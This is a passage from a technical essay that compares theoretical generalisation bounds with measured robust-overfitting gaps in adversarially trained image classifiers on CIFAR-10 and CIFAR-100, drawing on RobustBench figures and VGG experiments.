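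*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to the memorisation of one-hot labels, which assign probability 1 to the recorded class even when the image is ambiguous. It reports that a method designed to limit this memorisation removes much of the robust overfitting on several data sets. But wrong or overconfident labels can't be the whole explanation, because memorisation can cause robust overfitting even when every label is certain and correct.

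*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves this in terms of network size. If a network of polynomial size classifies clean inputs correctly, then about nd extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to fit every training ball as well. Resisting attacks on new data can require exponentially many parameters, as on the grid with hidden labels.

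That grid also provides an explicit example for d = 10. The linear classifier that makes no clean errors is the teacher of a bump network trained on 50,000 of the 2 million grid points. The network has zero clean risk and zero adversarial training loss. But an adversary with a radius larger than the tiny shift that encodes the labels can push any grid point outside the training set across the teacher's boundary, where no bump corrects the mistake, so the adversarial risk is at least 0.97.

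The same paper proves that adversarial training can converge to a network that memorises the training balls, generalises on clean inputs and fails under attack. The proof follows training through three stages for a two-layer convolutional network, with a width of order nd, on data with a particular structure. This is stronger evidence than an existence proof because it analyses the algorithm itself, but it covers only one architecture and one family of distributions. For a different family, Wang, Zhang and Arora proved that two-layer networks can fit noisy labels and still generalise under attack, so the outcome depends on the data.

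It also depends on the size of the network and the length of training. For a sample the size of CIFAR-10, a width of √n, as in Li and Telgarsky's limit, is about 220 units, while nd is about 154 million. They also stop training early, before the network can memorise the balls. Both theorems can therefore be true, and practical networks, with hundreds or thousands of units per layer and long training runs, fall between them.

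## Do the bounds match the gaps that are measured?

Nobody can compute the adversarial error of a large network exactly, because that would require finding the worst point in every perturbation ball. Experimenters run an attack instead. The most common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves the result back into the ball if it has left. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes an attack, which is a search, from a certificate, which is a proof. Every error an attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so the measured error can be lower than the true error.

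Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Alignment* how much test accuracy depends on the attack. They attacked the same ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways, with δ = 8/255. Their table gives test accuracy in per cent for ordinary adversarial training and for MART, a variant with a different loss.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
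| Ordinary | 82.92 | 51.81 | 50.34 | 46.74 |
| MART | 77.93 | 53.61 | 52.83 | 46.70 |

MART looks 1.8 points more robust against ten-step PGD, but the advantage disappears under AutoAttack. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, as in *ExGrad* (2026), where one setting of the training method raised accuracy against 20-step PGD to 59.23% but lowered accuracy against AutoAttack.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) estimates the robust generalisation gap by comparing accuracy on training and test images under the same attack, usually 10-step PGD. Both accuracies are estimates, so the measured gap can be too large or too small. For example, if a stronger attack raises the error by 5 percentage points on the test images and 10 on the training images, the measured gap shrinks by 5 points.

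Sampling error is a smaller problem. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured test error of a fixed network within 1.6 percentage points of its population value with 99% confidence.

### Robust overfitting

In 2018, Madry and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. It correctly classified nearly 100% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. In 2020, Rice and colleagues described how such gaps develop. Partway through training, the error on attacked test images stops falling and starts to rise, while the error on attacked training images keeps falling.

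The effect persists in recent experiments. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at epoch 108. They also trained with larger radii and give these test accuracies under attack, in per cent:

| Training radius δ | Epoch 10 | Best epoch | Last epoch | Fall from the best |
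|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 points |
| 12/255 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 points |
| 16/255 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 points |

Robust overfitting is comparatively mild at a radius δ of 2/255 and gets worse as δ grows to 8/255. Beyond that it appears to ease, but much of the apparent improvement comes from having less accuracy to lose. At the three largest radii, accuracy falls by 11%, 12% and 10% of its best value.

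Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help rule out classes that lack them, but they also raise the score of a wrong class that shares them. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on these features. As evidence, they report that a measure of how similar the features' contributions are across classes falls from 25.6 at the best epoch to 9.0 at the last, at δ = 8/255. They also prove, for a linear model with three classes, that training above a certain radius drops the shared features, even though using them would improve accuracy under attack.

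This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence from trained networks is correlational. If it is right, the norm-based bounds leave out something important, because they don't distinguish shared from class-specific features when the weights have the same size.

### The highest robust accuracies

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Its top entry for CIFAR-10 with δ = 8/255 is a 2024 network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The network's developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data.

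The second entry scores higher against AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but another attack reduces its accuracy to 73.10%. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, invites such tailored attacks so that researchers don't design defences that work only against AutoAttack. The benchmark's highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is 42.66%, from a 2023 network with a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

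In these numbers, the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy is 20.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.6 points on CIFAR-100. We can't calculate the robust generalisation gap from them because that also requires accuracy on attacked training images. For the CIFAR-10 leader, the measured robust generalisation gap can't exceed 26.3 points, even if the model classifies every attacked training image correctly.

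Smaller networks trained without the extra images do much worse. The best 18-layer network of Wang and colleagues reaches 51.65% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 28.08% on CIFAR-100. More data probably explains part of the difference, but the leading network is also much larger, and its synthetic images don't come from the original population. We therefore can't use this comparison to test whether the gap shrinks like 1/√n.

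### Eighty-eight VGG networks

In their 2026 paper, Xiao and colleagues test the factors in their Rademacher bound on 88 trained VGG networks, which are convolutional classifiers named after their number of layers. They use VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19, each trained on 10,000 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

Training lasts 200 epochs, with a step size of 0.1 for the first 100, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The adversary uses ℓ∞ perturbations with δ = 8/255, taking 20 PGD steps in training and 40 in testing, each of size 2/255. The errors for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, in per cent, are:

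| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Standard | Attacked | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

The standard network has a robust generalisation gap of zero because the attack succeeds on every training and test image. The failure shows in the adversarial-clean gap, which is the increase in test error caused by the attack. This gap is 89.55 points for the standard network and 32.58 points for the adversarially trained network.

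### One factor from the attack, one from the weights

Xiao and colleagues explain these numbers by splitting each bound into two factors, C and W. C, which is not the Lipschitz constant here, contains everything fixed before training: sample size, depth, width, input norm and, for attacked images, δ. W is the product of the trained layers' Frobenius norms divided by the margin γ. They set γ to the fifth percentile of the training margins, measured on attacked images if training was adversarial.

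They then treat each gap as roughly proportional to its bound C·W. Adversarial training increases W, which would explain why the clean generalisation gap rises from 10.45 to 26.34 points. Attacking the images increases C, which would explain the further rise to 58.90. They think the second increase is unavoidable, but that better training methods might reduce the first.

Most of the increase in W comes from the norms. Adversarially trained networks also have smaller margins, but only modestly. Using the first or third percentile doesn't change the result. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small weights can't fit the attacked training images, so training has to find larger ones. They acknowledge that testing this explanation needs larger experiments.

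The order of the three gaps agrees with their account, but their sizes are harder to explain. The factor C for attacked images exceeds the factor for clean images by

(1 + δ/r)·h·√(log l).

This is about 900 for l = 19 and h = 512, the number of channels in VGG-19's widest layers. The measured gaps differ by a factor of only 2.2.

Moreover, almost all of the 900 is unrelated to the attack. It comes mainly from the width factor, which is in the bound of Xiao and colleagues even at δ = 0 but not in the clean bound of Golowich and colleagues. The attack contributes only a factor of 1 + δ/r, which is 1.03 when the pixels run from 0 to 1. So if the clean and adversarial bounds come from the same proof, the predicted increase is 3%, while the measured increase is 124%.

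The standard network is also a problem for the proportionality. Its robust generalisation gap should be larger than its clean gap of 10.45 points, but it is zero. Xiao and colleagues set this case aside because the network fits none of the attacked training images. That is reasonable, but it limits the explanation to networks that do fit them.

The loss of clean accuracy also occurs outside VGG networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and finds that the robust ones have substantially lower clean accuracy. This finding doesn't show whether large weight norms cause the loss.

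### The weight-decay test

If large norms cause poor generalisation, shrinking them should improve it. Xiao and colleagues test this with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training. Adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks have smaller norms and smaller robust generalisation gaps with weight decay than without it.

The size of the effect is less impressive. In the VGG-19 plots, which cover all sample sizes, the products of norms range over several powers of ten, while the gaps stay between about 0.58 and 0.7.

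A second experiment varies the weight decay on VGG-16 from 0.001 to 0.009, whereas the other experiments mostly use 0.0005. Stronger decay reduces the norms but raises the training error. From 0.006 upwards, the fifth-percentile margin is negative, which makes W negative and the bound meaningless. At 0.009, the error is 90% on both training and test images, no better than guessing among ten classes.

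The gap is zero at a weight decay of 0.009, where the training and test errors are equal, although Xiao and colleagues report that it is smallest at intermediate values, from about 0.003 to 0.007. The network trained at 0.009 has learned nothing, so a small gap is a poor criterion for choosing the weight decay.

The lowest product of norms for the adversarially trained network is 6.01 × 10¹², about three times the 1.90 × 10¹² from standard training. This is consistent with the idea that robust fitting requires larger weights.

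The test is better evidence than a comparison between standard and adversarial training, because the experimenters change the size of the weights directly. But weight decay, like the penalty of Jin and colleagues, also makes the training set harder to fit, and a poorer fit alone can narrow the gap. A more convincing test would compare networks with different norms but the same error on attacked training images.

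### What can a correlation show when the bound exceeds a billion?

Xiao and colleagues give a figure of more than 10⁹ for their bounds on CIFAR-10, but it includes only the norms and the margin. For a network with 11 layers and ten million weights, trained on 50,000 images, the other factors in the theorem multiply that figure by roughly 70,000. It would then take about 10³³ training images to bring the bound below 1.

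The companion theorem removes a factor of √d ≈ 55 from the bound for ℓ∞ attacks, but the products of ℓ1 row norms in it exceed 10²⁰ for VGG-16 and VGG-19.

No experiment could contradict such a bound. What the experiments test is the further hypothesis that the quantities in the bound predict the gap.

A vacuous bound could still help to choose between networks if it ranked them reliably. Across the 88 networks, adversarial training does go with both larger norms and larger gaps. But it also changes many other things about a network, including its margins and its use of shared features, and any of these would correlate with the gap as well.

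Norms also can't determine the gap by themselves. Any trained network still computes the same function if we add one hidden ReLU with incoming weights of a million and outgoing weights of zero. Its margins and gap are unchanged, but W can increase by a factor of thousands or more. Weight decay usually prevents such useless weights, so a correlation between norms and gaps depends on the training method and may not carry over to another.

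The relation between W and the robust generalisation gap can be weak across networks of different depths. In the CIFAR-10 plots, W rises from around 10⁹ for VGG-11 to at least 10¹² for VGG-19, but the gap is about 0.6 to 0.7 for both.

### The bounds side by side

The table compares the main types of bound with the measurements. "Stability" refers to the bound for convex losses, and "volume" refers to the upper bound for the constructed bump network.

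| | Quantity | More data (n) | Larger radius (δ) | More depth or width | Value at realistic size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | adversarial-clean gap | no change | proportional to δ | grows with the product of norms | usually vacuous with that product |
| Rademacher | robust generalisation gap | falls like 1/√n | proportional to r + δ | h·√(l·log(3l)) times the Frobenius norms | vacuous, above 10⁹ |
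| PAC-Bayes | robust generalisation gap | falls like 1/√n | proportional to r + δ | l·√(h·log(lh)) times the norm terms | vacuous |
| Stability | robust generalisation gap | falls to a level set by δ | rises in a straight line | only through the gradients | vacuous after part of one epoch |
| Volume | excess adversarial risk | grows like n | grows like (4δ)^d | no change, given a perfect teacher | unknown, as it depends on the data's density |
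| Measured | robust generalisation gap | falls slowly | overfitting worsens up to 8/255 | little change | 0.59 for VGG-19 |

The PAC-Bayes and Rademacher rows assume fixed norms and margins while n, δ or the network's size changes. In practice, training changes the norms and margins too.

The CIFAR-100 experiments of Xiao and colleagues allow a rough check of how the bounds depend on sample size. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 training images raises the clean test accuracy of standard VGG-16 from 26% to 63%, but raises the accuracy of adversarially trained VGG-16 under attack only from 12% to 19%. If all these networks fit their training data perfectly, the clean generalisation gap falls from 74 to 37 percentage points and the robust gap from 88 to 81.

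A rate of 1/√n would multiply each gap by 0.45. The measured factor is close to that for the clean gap, at 0.50, but it is 0.92 for the robust gap. A slower fall doesn't contradict the theorem, since W may grow with n and the bound is far above 1. One would also expect a slower fall if a large part of the gap doesn't depend on n, as in the stability bound. However, the robust test error starts close to its maximum here, and Xiao and colleagues consider 50,000 images too few to train VGG networks well on CIFAR-100.

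None of the bounds matches the measured effect of the radius δ. Raising δ from 2/255 to 8/255 increases r + δ by only 2%, but multiplies (4δ)^d by more than 10^1849 for CIFAR-10. The measured change is between these two, with overfitting growing from mild to pronounced. The norm-based bounds could still account for this change if W rises with δ, but the VGG experiments can't test that because they use only one radius.

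A single radius δ may also be too crude. Wang and colleagues identified the training images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could push across the decision boundary. Leaving these images unperturbed during training, or perturbing them by only 0.8/255, barely affected the network's final robustness. Doing the same to the other images damaged it severely. The uniform bounds use the same radius for every training image, so they can't capture this difference.

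The evidence on depth and width is more consistent. Chu found no sharp growth with either in small MNIST networks. VGG-19 does slightly better under attack than VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 (21% compared with 19%). This supports the view that the depth and width factors are artefacts of the proofs.

Better proofs might remove those factors, but they can't make a uniform bound small for a class that contains the trained VGG-19. *Does Order Matter* infers a large complexity from a large gap, and the same step works with the measured numbers. If we take the gap of 0.589 at face value and subtract the confidence term of 0.022, the adversarial Rademacher complexity must be at least about

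(0.589 − 0.022)/2 ≈ 0.28.

The complexity can be at most 0.5, so computing it exactly would lower the bound on the gap from more than a billion to between 0.59 and 1.02. The bound would still be the same for every network in the class, including any that generalise well.
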